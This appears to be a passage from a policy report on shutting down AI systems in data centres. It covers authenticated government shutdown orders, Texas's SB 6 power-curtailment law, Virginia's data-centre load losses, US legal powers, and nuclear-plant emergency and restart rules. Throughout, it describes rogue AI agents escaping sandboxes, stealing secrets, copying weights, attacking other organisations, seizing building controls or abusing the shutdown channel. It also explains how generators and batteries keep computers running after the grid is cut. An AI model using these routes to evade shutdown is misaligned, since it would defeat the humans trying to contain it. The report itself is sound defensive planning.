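|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | Two officials sign and send live order 0417. It tells the operator to stop tenant 12's jobs in Hall 3, disable their restart and failover, and leave other tenants running. It expires at 03:30 | An order that one official sends by mistake |
| 03:01 | The operator's equipment checks the signatures, number and expiry time, and sends a receipt | A forged, altered or replayed order |
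| 03:02 | The duty manager calls the government on the number on file, repeats the order and reads out where tenant 12's machines are | An order sent with stolen keys, or one that names the wrong hall |
| 03:04 | The government's duty officer confirms that the details are right | A misunderstanding by the duty manager |
| 03:15 | The duty manager reports that the jobs stopped at 03:14 and have not restarted | An order that the operator received but failed to carry out |

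A forged order would normally fail at 03:01. If the attacker had stolen both keys, the call at 03:02 would expose it, because the duty officer would have no record of order 0417.

If the receipt does not arrive, the government cannot tell whether the order or only the receipt was lost. NERC's *COM-002-4* (2017), the grid standard for these conversations, requires the sender to take alternative action when no response comes. Here the duty officer would resend the order by satellite phone under the same order number, so that the operator would not mistake it for a new one. If that failed too, the duty officer would contact the cloud provider and send someone to the building.

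The two sides should also agree in advance what happens if the operator loses contact after receiving a valid order. The operator could reasonably stop tenant 12 anyway, but not close the whole site without confirmation.

If the officials had typed Hall 4 by mistake, their signatures would still be valid, but the duty manager would see that the hospital group, not tenant 12, has machines there. Unlike Hawaii's broadcasters, the operator should be allowed to point out such an error, but it should not be allowed to use the call to argue about whether the agent is dangerous.

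An order against the wrong agent would pass all of these checks if its details were consistent. Only the developer, or an official who had looked at the evidence separately, could catch the error. The government therefore needs a recall message ready to send over the same channel, with the same signatures and the number of the order it cancels.

### Speed and checking

The checks in the example take four minutes. OpenAI took more than five hours to act on its alert of 19 July, so four more minutes would have made little difference. Hawaii would have only 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public of a missile from North Korea, according to its Department of Defense, but still decided that a second approval was worth the delay.

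An agent could still copy its weights or steal another password in four minutes. As soon as the operator verifies the order's signatures, it could block the agent's outside connections, then wait for confirmation before doing anything harder to reverse.

The amount of checking should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Pausing a training run for a few minutes does little harm, so if an order to stop one has valid signatures, the operator should stop the run first and then call to confirm the order. If the order is to switch off a model that hospitals use, the operator should call first, unless the model is already doing serious harm.

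### Forged orders as attacks

A channel that can close every large data centre in a country is an attractive target. A foreign state could use it to disable hospitals and banks without breaking into any of them, and criminals could threaten to use it unless they were paid. A rogue agent might use it to switch off the AI tools that investigators were using against it.

The channel should therefore carry messages to people, who operate the switches, rather than control the switches directly. This adds a few minutes to a shutdown but means that stolen keys alone cannot turn anything off. Each operator should have its own set of keys, and an order covering many sites should need a third official's approval.

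Attackers might also try to block a genuine order, for example by flooding the duty manager's phone with calls. Sending a short automatic test message over each route every few minutes would let both sides see when one had stopped working.

A forged recall could be more dangerous than a forged shutdown, because it could bring a rogue agent back online. A recall should let the operator reconnect other tenants straight away, but the suspect system should stay off until it meets the conditions for restart.

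A false order can do lasting damage even if it causes no immediate harm. Hara wrote that Hawaii's false alert severely damaged public trust in the agency and its warning systems. A data-centre manager who had once closed a site because of a forged order might hesitate to follow a genuine one.

### Priority telephone services

Ordinary phone lines become congested in an emergency, so the United States has three priority services (CISA, 2023). The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) gives calls priority on landline networks and works from phones anywhere in the world. The Wireless Priority Service gives calls priority on mobile networks. Telecommunications Service Priority gives important phone and data lines priority for repair or installation. Joining GETS is free, and mobile companies waive their charges for the wireless service.

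AI data centres could probably join. CISA lists information technology among the eligible industries, and its *GETS Eligibility* includes computer centres among the places that may need the service. Data centres would have to apply before an emergency. According to CISA's *Requesting TSP*, an organisation must request repair priority before a line fails, and approval can take up to 30 days and lasts three years.

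Hawaii's emergency agency had access to the priority calling services, but no employee reported using them during the 38 minutes. Investigators found no sign that the services had failed, and 19 priority calls by unidentified users went through that day, NPSTC reported. The agency's main problem was that it had too few people to answer so many calls from the public, and priority calling would not have solved that. A data centre needs a phone number that only the government knows, and staff who have practised using priority calling.

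Priority calling does not prove who is on the line, and it won't help if attackers have taken over the operator's own phone system.

### Security clearances

A government may learn from secret intelligence that a model is dangerous. The operator does not need to see that evidence to obey an order, so the order should contain nothing secret. Otherwise a duty manager without a security clearance might be unable to read it.

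Clearances matter more for confirming an order and for restarting. After the false alert, Pacific Command added Hawaii's agency to a classified conference call so it could verify a missile report almost immediately. A data-centre operator and its main AI tenants could each have two or three cleared employees who can hear why the government is acting and help find the cause. Vetting can take months and may exclude foreign citizens, which is awkward for AI companies with international staff. An ordinary background check should be enough for the duty managers.

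### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal. The White House announced the agreement five days later, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

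Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. It was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also used different names for these incidents, though a disagreement about what counts as one would matter much more. The White House said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and announced a channel for "SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's government referred to "AI incidents".

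Bessent said on 10 November that the wider talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the alert channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models, but that he gave no starting date. Shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, the governments still had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

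A channel between governments needs many of the same protections, including proof of the sender's identity, staff at all hours and a backup route. But the governments can only warn each other or ask for help, because neither can give the other an order. A reply confirms that the message arrived but doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The sender may also hesitate, because a warning could reveal a secret model or a weakness in its defences, and the other side may suspect a trick.

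The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake about who is behind an attack. RAND built this uncertainty into its rogue-agent exercise. If an American company lost control of an agent that then attacked Chinese networks, a quick admission from the US government could keep China from treating the attack as an act of war. The message should include technical details that China could check, such as the network addresses the agent was using. If a copy were running in a Shenzhen data centre, the Chinese government would need its own channel to the operator to stop it.

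## Texas's law on disconnecting large data centres

Since the start of 2026, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6) has required electricity companies to be able to cut off large new customers, including data centres, when the grid runs short of power. The law took effect in June 2025. It is meant to protect the grid, regardless of what the computers are running, but it is a useful model for AI emergencies because it puts a switch outside the building, where neither the data centre's staff nor its software can easily block it. However, engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid supply fails.

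### What SB 6 requires

In February 2021 a winter storm left Texas short of electricity, and millions of households lost power while industrial sites nearby kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that SB 6 could prevent this from happening again.

ERCOT, the nonprofit that runs the grid for most of Texas, decides when demand has to fall. In an emergency it gives the order to the local utility, which cuts the supply or passes the order on. SB 6 provides for demand to fall in four situations:

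| | Who it covers | When it applies | Notice | When normal use may resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced cuts | New customers connected directly to high-voltage transmission lines | ERCOT orders controlled power cuts | None specified | Not specified |
| Backup-generator orders | New or expanded sites of 75 megawatts or more, with backup for at least half their demand | ERCOT has used its other market options, except those reserved for steadying frequency | "Reasonable notice" | Not specified |
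| Sharing a site with an existing power plant | New sites of 75 megawatts or more | Events chosen by the state utility commission | Decided case by case | Decided case by case |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of 75 megawatts or more | ERCOT expects an emergency | At least 24 hours | When the alert ends or the site can return safely |

Seventy-five megawatts would power about 60,000 H100 chips, at roughly 800 per megawatt. The text of the law sets no minimum size for the forced cuts, and Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a law firm's summary, describes them as applying to every non-critical customer that connects at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025. A 30-megawatt AI data centre could therefore be subject to them, although Utility Dive reported that the cuts also start at 75 megawatts.

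Older data centres have no duty to prepare for forced power cuts. ERCOT (2025) reported that the large loads it had approved, mostly data centres and cryptocurrency mines, had already drawn as much as 3,352 megawatts at once. The duty covers none of that demand, which would be enough to power more than two million H100s.

For the sites the law covers, the utility must have a procedure and any necessary equipment in place before it connects the customer. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) calls the equipment "remote curtailment equipment", which suggests that the utility can cut the supply without sending anyone to the site. The utility must confer with the customer where feasible but does not need the customer's consent.

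A backup-generator order lets the operator choose between running its generators and using less power. ERCOT accepts either, since both relieve the grid equally. SB 6 does not excuse a breach of pollution limits, so an operator that had used up its permitted generator hours would have to use less power.

ERCOT can measure its spare generation and tell customers when the shortage is over. A government that ordered an AI shutdown would have no comparable way to measure whether the rogue agent was gone.

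### How much of the law is working

The legislature left most of the detail to the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT, which have not finished working it out. In spring 2026 the commission's *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer* (2026) set out the rule for data centres that share a site with an existing power plant. In July the commission approved an AI data centre next to a wind farm on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies. The decision could become a template for similar projects, according to Wilden's *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (2026).

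The commission adopted its general standards for connecting large customers on 18 September. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission had softened the standards since March by removing a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines.

ERCOT is also building software, the Large Load Curtailment Manager, to help its control room decide when large customers must cut their power use, and send them instructions. *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) said that the first version would cover data centres beside power plants and that a later one would add those with backup generators. The trigger points were not final in June. On 6 October ERCOT was still presenting draft rules for the order in which it would call on customers, according to the agenda in its *SB6 Large Load Curtailment* (2026), so nobody could have tested the finished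 procedure by then. The paid scheme was further behind. The commission had received no filings on it when the law firm Lloyd Gosselink wrote *Now What?*.

Texas utilities had already made very large forced power cuts in 2021. Some of these cuts worsened the shortage by shutting off gas facilities that supplied power stations. Many of the gas companies had not registered these sites as critical. SB 6 exempts gas facilities designated as critical from its forced-cut duty, but the exemption only helps if the list of critical sites is accurate. A government closing a shared data centre would likewise need an accurate list of critical tenants.

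Texas has also shown how much influence a government has over a data centre before it connects to the grid. In August Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections and ordered an audit of the queue, which had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times ERCOT's record demand. Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that companies could be refused access to the grid if they failed to disclose who owned and financed their projects. A regulator could ask for AI shutdown equipment at the same stage, when installing it is cheapest and the company badly wants permission to open.

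### Why the computers stay on

When the grid supply fails, batteries take over immediately and run the computers until diesel generators start. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes three main designs. Some data centres have large battery systems that each supply 2 to 5 megawatts. Others put a small battery system of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each server rack. A third design uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

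A 75-megawatt site might therefore have between 15 and 38 large battery systems, or around 20,000 small ones. Switching off 20,000 batteries by hand is impractical in an emergency. But they last only minutes, so it would be enough to keep the generators from starting and wait for the batteries to run down.

The utility cannot do that from outside, because the generators belong to the data centre. If the operator refuses to help, or an agent has taken over the building's control system, opening the utility's switch will leave the computers running for as long as the diesel lasts. Many data centres store enough for a day or more. A site next to a power plant may have another source of electricity.

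To use power as a way of stopping an AI system, the people on site would have to:

1. End the system's jobs, and disable restart and failover at other sites.
2. Lock the generators so that they cannot start.
3. Disconnect the grid and any neighbouring power plant.
4. Switch off the batteries or let them run down.

Fire alarms, door locks, the government's order channel and the storage for activity logs need a separate power supply that stays on during a shutdown. Cutting power to the log storage could destroy evidence that investigators need.

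The operator should test all four steps together. SB 6 requires only that the utility be able to cut the load, so a data centre could pass a test of the utility's switch without stopping any of its chips.

### The Virginia disconnections

Backup systems at data centres in northern Virginia worked well during a grid disturbance in 2024, but the result alarmed grid operators. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. The fault had not cleared, so the attempts produced six faults in 82 seconds.

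Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load switched to backup power. The load belonged to 60 data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. The data centres' own equipment made the switch, and no utility had disconnected any of them.

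Many of the sites had a control system that counted voltage dips. If it detected three within a minute, it moved the site to backup power and kept it there until somebody switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

A power grid has to match supply and demand continuously. When a lot of demand disappears, generators speed up and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. If it rises too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which can cause a blackout. Voltage also rises, because less power flows through the lines. In this case the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. The voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage.

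NERC concluded that the incident had not endangered the grid but that a larger one might. It asked grid operators to study how much load they could lose at once, watch for sudden losses, and agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. In September 2025 it issued a Level 2 alert, which makes recommendations and requires companies to respond. According to Texas RE's *Large Load Update*, responses were due in early January 2026.

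A larger incident came on 22 July 2026, again in Virginia. A mechanical failure disabled a power line, and 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of data centres to disconnect, according to PJM, the region's grid operator. In total, about 3,800 megawatts disconnected, the largest such loss in PJM's history. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the peak frequency as 60.092 hertz. PJM's control room brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, of the 30 allowed.

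Six days earlier, the federal energy regulator, FERC, had ordered NERC to write binding standards for large computing sites. NERC must submit the first standards, covering how these sites connect and what data their owners provide, by the end of 2026. Standards for staying connected during brief disturbances should follow in 2027. Texas has moved faster. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains such rules for large computing sites, and the rules took effect on 1 August.

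NERC's draft would also require the owners and operators of computing sites to register if the site uses at least 50 megawatts and connects at 100 kilovolts or more. The power threshold in SB 6 is higher, at 75 megawatts. The register is meant for grid reliability, but officials in an AI emergency could use it to find out who runs a large data centre.

### Stopping and restarting without a blackout

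An AI shutdown can disturb the grid even if nobody touches the power supply, because idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones.

Disconnecting a single site poses little risk to the grid. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use about 125 megawatts, a twelfth of the load that Virginia lost in 2024. That loss moved the grid's frequency by less than a tenth of one per cent. Officials who need to stop one such site should tell the grid operator but not wait for permission.

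But if an agent had spread across a cloud region and the government closed 30 clusters of this size at once, the grid would lose about as much load as it did in July 2026. The resulting rise in voltage could then cause neighbouring data centres to switch to their generators. Texas would have a smaller safety margin than Virginia because ERCOT runs a separate grid, while Virginia belongs to a much larger one that covers most of the eastern half of the continent.

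The government could reduce this risk by isolating all 30 networks immediately and then stopping the computers in stages. Stopping one cluster every 30 seconds would take about 15 minutes, during which the grid operator could turn down power stations. The operator should choose the pace, since it knows how much load the grid can lose at that hour, and the government should choose the order, starting with the sites where the agent is most active.

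Restarting is usually less urgent than shutting down. If a grid operator allowed a 125-megawatt site to add 10 megawatts a minute, the site would be back at full power in about 13 minutes, a trivial delay after an investigation lasting days. The time of day matters more, because the grid operator might reasonably ask the site to wait until night if the afternoon is hot and there is little spare generation. A government's restart conditions should require the data centre's operator to agree a time and a rate of increase with the grid's control room. The data centre's operator should also confirm that its generators and batteries are back in their normal settings, since whoever locked them during the shutdown may no longer be on site.

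### Powers that clearly apply

SB 6 does not let anyone cut off a data centre because of what is running inside it. An official who wanted to do that would have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

A court order is the most dependable option. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order lasting up to 14 days without first hearing from the company, and can extend it once for good cause. The government would still have to show that the company was probably breaking some law. It would also need time to prepare its case, so a court order is better suited to keeping a system off than to stopping it at short notice.

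If somebody is using a data centre's computers to commit a crime, investigators can ask a judge for a warrant to seize them. Warrants can also authorise remote action, as in 2021, when the FBI used one to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers across the United States. A warrant would suit an emergency in which criminals had hijacked a model, but it would be less suitable if an agent had acted on its own, because most crimes require a person to have acted with intent.

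The president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to ban dealings with foreign companies after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. A ban could stop an American cloud provider from renting chips to a foreign developer, but it would not cover an American developer's own runaway agent.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Secretary of Energy emergency powers that clearly apply to power shortages. The Secretary can order changes in how companies generate, deliver and transmit power. In January 2026, as a winter storm approached, the Department of Energy used these powers to let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centres. ERCOT's *New Market Facing Functionalities* (2026) lists "202C" among the planned uses of its new software, so ERCOT evidently expects more of these orders. As under SB 6, though, the computers can keep running on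 diesel during such an order.

### Powers that might apply

Section 202(c) covers emergencies arising from shortages or "other causes". A government lawyer could argue that an AI agent attacking power stations is one of those causes, and that the secretary may therefore stop electricity delivery to the data centre it runs in. That argument is reasonable if the grid is in danger but very weak if the agent is attacking banks.

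Section 215A of the same Act is a closer match. Once the president has identified a "grid security emergency" in writing, the Secretary of Energy can give orders to the owners, operators and users of critical electricity infrastructure, without notice or a hearing. A large data centre is arguably such a user. An imminent cyberattack can count as an emergency. But the law refers to a "malicious act", and it is unclear whether software can commit one if no person meant any harm. Congress passed this section in 2015, when few legislators were thinking about that question.

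The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this power covers the internet. Even on the broadest reading, the Act would more easily justify cutting a data centre's network links than stopping its computers.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas's *Substantive Rules Applicable to Electric Service Providers* (2001) lets transmission companies interrupt service to limit damage from a grid disturbance. The version in force at the end of 2024 also mentions cases in which continuing service would endanger people or property. A dangerous AI system might fit those words, though the commission was surely thinking of damaged power lines. The governor has a better argument for shutting down a data centre under the state's disaster law, which lets him or her commandeer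 private property to cope with a disaster, subject to compensation. The law's definition of a disaster includes a "cybersecurity event". Once in control of a data centre, state officials could turn it off.

A president without a suitable statute might claim a general power to act in an emergency. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

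Two recent proposals in Congress address the deployment of AI and the construction of data centres, but neither is designed for a data centre that is already running a dangerous system. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep developers from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in federal testing, with fines of at least a million dollars a day. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres.

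Congress could do more with a small change to section 215A. It could extend the definition of an emergency to attacks by AI systems that nobody controls, and add data-centre operators and developers to those who must obey orders. Orders under that section already expire after 15 days unless the secretary renews them, a safeguard the British proposal lacks. The amended law would also need to specify that an order to stop computing applies to batteries and generators as well as the grid supply.

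## Exercises, hotlines and restart approval at US nuclear plants

NC12 would have required British data centres to hold exercises and to have a secure channel, incident reporting and restart conditions. American nuclear plants have had to meet all four requirements for more than 40 years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, rewrote its emergency rules in 1980 in response to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open, and part of the reactor core later melted. Managers took almost three hours to declare an emergency. When they called the NRC, they reached an answering service, and the agency learned of the accident only when its regional office opened at 7:45.

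### Four classes of emergency

*Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations contains most of these rules and sorts emergencies into four classes. The table adds an invented AI equivalent for each.

| Class | At a nuclear plant | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of unusual event | Safety may have slipped, but nobody outside the plant needs to act | An agent gets out of its sandbox and reaches the internet |
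| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially or may do so. Any release of radiation should be small | An agent gains administrator access to a server |
| Site area emergency | Major safety functions have failed or probably will, but dangerous radiation should stay within the site | Agents take over a research cluster |
| General emergency | Core damage is under way or imminent, and dangerous radiation may spread beyond the site | Agents attack another organisation |

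On this scale, OpenAI would have had an unusual event on 26 May, an alert on 26 June and a general emergency on 9 July. Staff could have chosen the class without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because each AI entry describes something they can observe.

Nuclear operators choose an emergency's class by comparing conditions at the plant with a list of emergency action levels, such as a particular pressure in the building around the reactor. The company agrees the first list with state and local officials, the NRC approves it, and the company reviews it with the officials every year.

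Once the instruments show that the plant has passed one of these levels, staff have 15 minutes to declare the emergency. The rule forbids them to use that time as a "grace period" to fix the problem and avoid declaring an emergency, but they can still take urgent steps to protect the public. An AI company would need the same prohibition, since engineers who think they are close to a fix are likely to want more time.

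### Deadlines and telephone lines

After declaring an emergency, a plant has 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. Under the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, it must call the NRC immediately afterwards, and within an hour of the declaration. The table shows the latest times these rules allow and how the same deadlines would have applied to OpenAI on 19 July, when a security alert arrived at 12:03.

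| Step | Time since the first sign | OpenAI, 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an emergency | 15 minutes | 12:18 |
| Notify state and local authorities | 30 minutes | 12:33 |
| Warn the public, if officials decide it is urgent | About 45 minutes | 12:48 |
| Notify the NRC | 75 minutes | 13:18 |

OpenAI's agents read the company's stored secrets at 14:43, so a regulator would have known about the emergency for 85 minutes by then.

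Nuclear plants call state officials first because they, rather than the NRC, order evacuations. AI companies should likewise first call whoever can limit the damage. In July that would have been Hugging Face, if OpenAI had known that its agents were there.

Plant staff call the NRC on the Emergency Notification System, a dedicated telephone line to the agency's operations centre. If the line is dead, they must use an ordinary phone or any other method that works. They must report any change for the worse, the results of their response, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The NRC can also ask them to keep the line open throughout the emergency. Requiring staff to report what they don't understand would be especially useful for AI, where the first sign of trouble may be an agent doing something nobody can yet explain.

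Plants test their lines to the NRC and to nearby state and local governments every month, and most of their other emergency lines every year. A plant's emergency plan must name the people in charge at both ends of these lines, with alternates, and mention that a way of authenticating messages exists, without revealing how it works. Every plant needs at least one communications system on site and one off site, each with backup power. Plants must also report a major loss of communications within eight hours. A similar rule would stop a data centre from leaving a broken out-of-band channel unrepaired and unreported until the next emergency.

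A separate data link sends the NRC readings of reactor pressure, temperature, radiation and weather in close to real time. Plants must switch it on within an hour of declaring an alert or a more serious emergency. It saves staff from reading numbers out over the phone and lets the NRC check what they report. A data centre could send figures on network traffic and on which jobs were running, but these would be harder to interpret than a temperature reading that shows a reactor is overheating, because a busy chip could be doing any kind of work.

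The NRC also requires plants to report some events that fall short of an emergency, within one, four or eight hours depending on the event. The eight-hour category includes any condition that "could have prevented" important safety equipment from working. Peers objected to very similar words in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill because they feared too many pointless reports. The American rule limits the number of reports by exempting the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system was working. British ministers could write the same exception into their regulations for data centres.

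### Exercises every two years

Every plant must hold an emergency exercise at least once every two years, and state and local authorities take part in a full exercise on the same cycle. A new plant has to hold one before it can run at full power. In a full exercise, staff and officials go to their posts, make the calls and send out teams. They don't touch the reactor, because the rules let plants use a control-room simulator. This is a good compromise for AI too, since a developer could build a copy of its control software and let staff stop simulated jobs as often as they liked. But the simulator would only be as good as its builders' knowledge of the real system, so it could not replace a live test of failover.

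The company that runs the plant writes the scenario and sends it to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise. Over eight years, its exercises must include an armed attack on the site, an emergency that becomes serious very quickly, and an event with little or no release of radiation, in which the right decision is to leave the public where they are. Scenarios must also give "reasonable assurance" that participants haven't learned what to expect. An exercise in which the right decision is to keep running would be useful for AI data centres, because a site that always shuts down in exercises may do so too readily in practice.

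The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges the state and local response in an exercise, and the NRC judges the plant's. The NRC bases its overall finding on both assessments. AI exercises would also need to assess the government and the data centre separately, because an official could send a shutdown order to the wrong company even if the data centre made no mistakes.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Memorandum of Understanding Between NRC and FEMA* uses FEMA's definition of a deficiency: a failure, such as not warning a town, serious enough to cast doubt on whether the authorities could protect people living near the plant. FEMA normally expects the authorities to correct a deficiency and demonstrate the correction within 120 days. The plant must correct every weakness found in its own review of an exercise.

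If the NRC can't conclude that the plan would work, it requires a remedial exercise covering the parts that went wrong. If it finds that preparedness is inadequate and nobody fixes the problem within four months, it has to decide whether to shut the reactor down. These consequences give the exercises much more force than those in NC12. The plant is penalized even when the county is at fault, which may seem unfair but gives the company a strong reason to help the county improve.

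### Looser oversight in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered what he called a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The classes, deadlines and exercises described above were still in force in late August 2026, but the NRC (2026) proposed an alternative to some of them on 1 July. The proposal would let reactors of every type use "performance-based" emergency planning, an option that developers of small and unconventional reactors have had since 2023. Instead of following a detailed list of planning standards, these developers show in drills that their staff can perform the necessary tasks.

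The July package would also let the emergency planning zone, normally about ten miles around a large plant, vary with the reactor's design. It runs to more than 550 pages and could save the NRC and the industry as much as $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In May, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 29 December as the expected date for the final rule. The package was evidently still pending on 22 October, when the NRC finalised a different rule and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under Trump's order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

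Performance-based rules would suit AI data centres because engineers have not agreed on the best equipment for isolating a tenant. A regulator could require an operator to stop an agent within 15 minutes and let the operator choose the method. But this works only if somebody independent watches the drills, and in March the NRC announced changes that would cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38 per cent. It partly justified the cut by citing the industry's strong record in areas such as emergency preparedness.

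The NRC has also decided to stop leading the mock attacks, separate from the emergency exercises, that test plants' armed guards. By 2028 the plants will lead them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists sees a wider retreat, writing in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that a proposed security rule would let owners dramatically weaken their defences to save money. A record of good exercises is a poor reason to watch them less closely, since the inspectors' presence may be part of why the record is good.

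### The hole at Davis-Besse

Appendix E has only one sentence on restarting after an accident, which requires each plant to describe the criteria for deciding when people may re-enter the facility and when operation may resume. The NRC's treatment of Davis-Besse, a plant on the shore of Lake Erie in Ohio, shows much more clearly what a restart can involve.

A reactor vessel is a thick steel pot that holds the nuclear fuel and hot water under high pressure. The water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. The control rods, which slow or stop the reaction, enter Davis-Besse's vessel through nozzles in its lid, known as the reactor head. In early 2001 inspectors found dangerous cracks in such nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, and in August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors about the condition of their nozzles.

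The NRC wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, preferred to wait until it next refuelled the reactor, at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency dropped it when the company offered to shut down on 16 February. On 6 March workers found a hole in the reactor head. Leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel and left only a stainless-steel lining, about a centimetre thick, to hold in the water.

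The NRC later estimated a chance of about six in a thousand that the damage would have led to an accident harming the core over the plant's last year of operation. That is extremely high for a nuclear plant. Being able to calculate such a figure gives nuclear regulators an advantage over any future AI regulator, since nobody could calculate a comparable one for the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

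In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general criticised the decision to let the plant run into February. The inspector general found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy expense had strongly influenced the agency, which appeared to demand "absolute proof of a safety problem" before closing a plant. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the criticism. The company had also misled the agency about its earlier inspections, so the NRC did not know how bad the plant's condition was.

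In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no guidance written specifically for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so its staff had adapted guidance meant for changes to a plant's licence. Inspectors based permanently at Davis-Besse had not prevented the corrosion, which had been developing for years. An AI regulator would therefore need a standard for stopping as well as one for restarting, and should settle in advance who has to prove what. Waiting for proof that an agent is dangerous would repeat the NRC's mistake, and an agent can do its damage in hours.

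### The restart panel and its checklist

NRC inspectors arrived on 12 March, soon after the agency learned of the hole, and the next day the agency recorded six commitments by FirstEnergy. The company had to preserve the damaged parts as evidence, find the cause, look for similar corrosion elsewhere, get approval for its repairs, assess how dangerous the damage had been, and meet the NRC to obtain permission to restart. The NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) describes what happened over the following two years.

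On 29 April the NRC set up an oversight panel for Davis-Besse. Its eight members included regional and headquarters officials, a risk analyst and the senior inspector at the plant. This mix was sensible because the local staff knew the plant and the others had less reason to defend earlier decisions about it.

The panel issued a restart checklist in August and revised it three times as inspectors learned more. The final version had 31 items under seven headings.

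| Heading | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 2 | Why the head corroded, and why the organisation missed it |
| Equipment | 6 | Replacing the reactor head |
| Programmes | 9 | Giving the NRC complete and accurate records |
| Management and staff | 2 | Whether changes in management were working |
| Readiness | 4 | Whether operators could run the plant safely |
| Licensing | 7 | Permission to use a head with some original X-rays missing |
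| Earlier commitments | 1 | Confirming that FirstEnergy had met all six |

The technical repair was fairly simple. FirstEnergy bought an unused head from a cancelled plant at Midland, Michigan, and installed it. Inspectors checked the head for leaks at normal operating pressure and temperature and found none. The company never established exactly how the hole had formed, because much of the physical evidence was missing. The NRC found its explanation plausible and decided that was enough for a plant with a new head.

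A developer could similarly replace a misbehaving model with an older one instead of working out precisely what went wrong. That would be reasonable if the older model had behaved well in the same job, but much less reassuring if the developer had trained both models the same way.

The checklist treated management as a separate problem, because a new reactor head would not have helped for long if managers had kept ignoring leaks. FirstEnergy produced seven reports on management, including its engineering, its safety review board and its failure to notice the damage. In 2003 it also commissioned an independent *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* from the consultants Performance, Safety, and Health Associates. NRC inspectors then examined whether the changes were having any effect and whether employees felt free to raise concerns.

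These inspections took longer than replacing the head. In December 2003, inspectors found problems with how staff were operating the plant, and the NRC later sent a team back to check that FirstEnergy had dealt with them. The company's system for finding and fixing faults still had weaknesses when the inspections ended, but the NRC judged it good enough for a restart and required further improvements afterwards.

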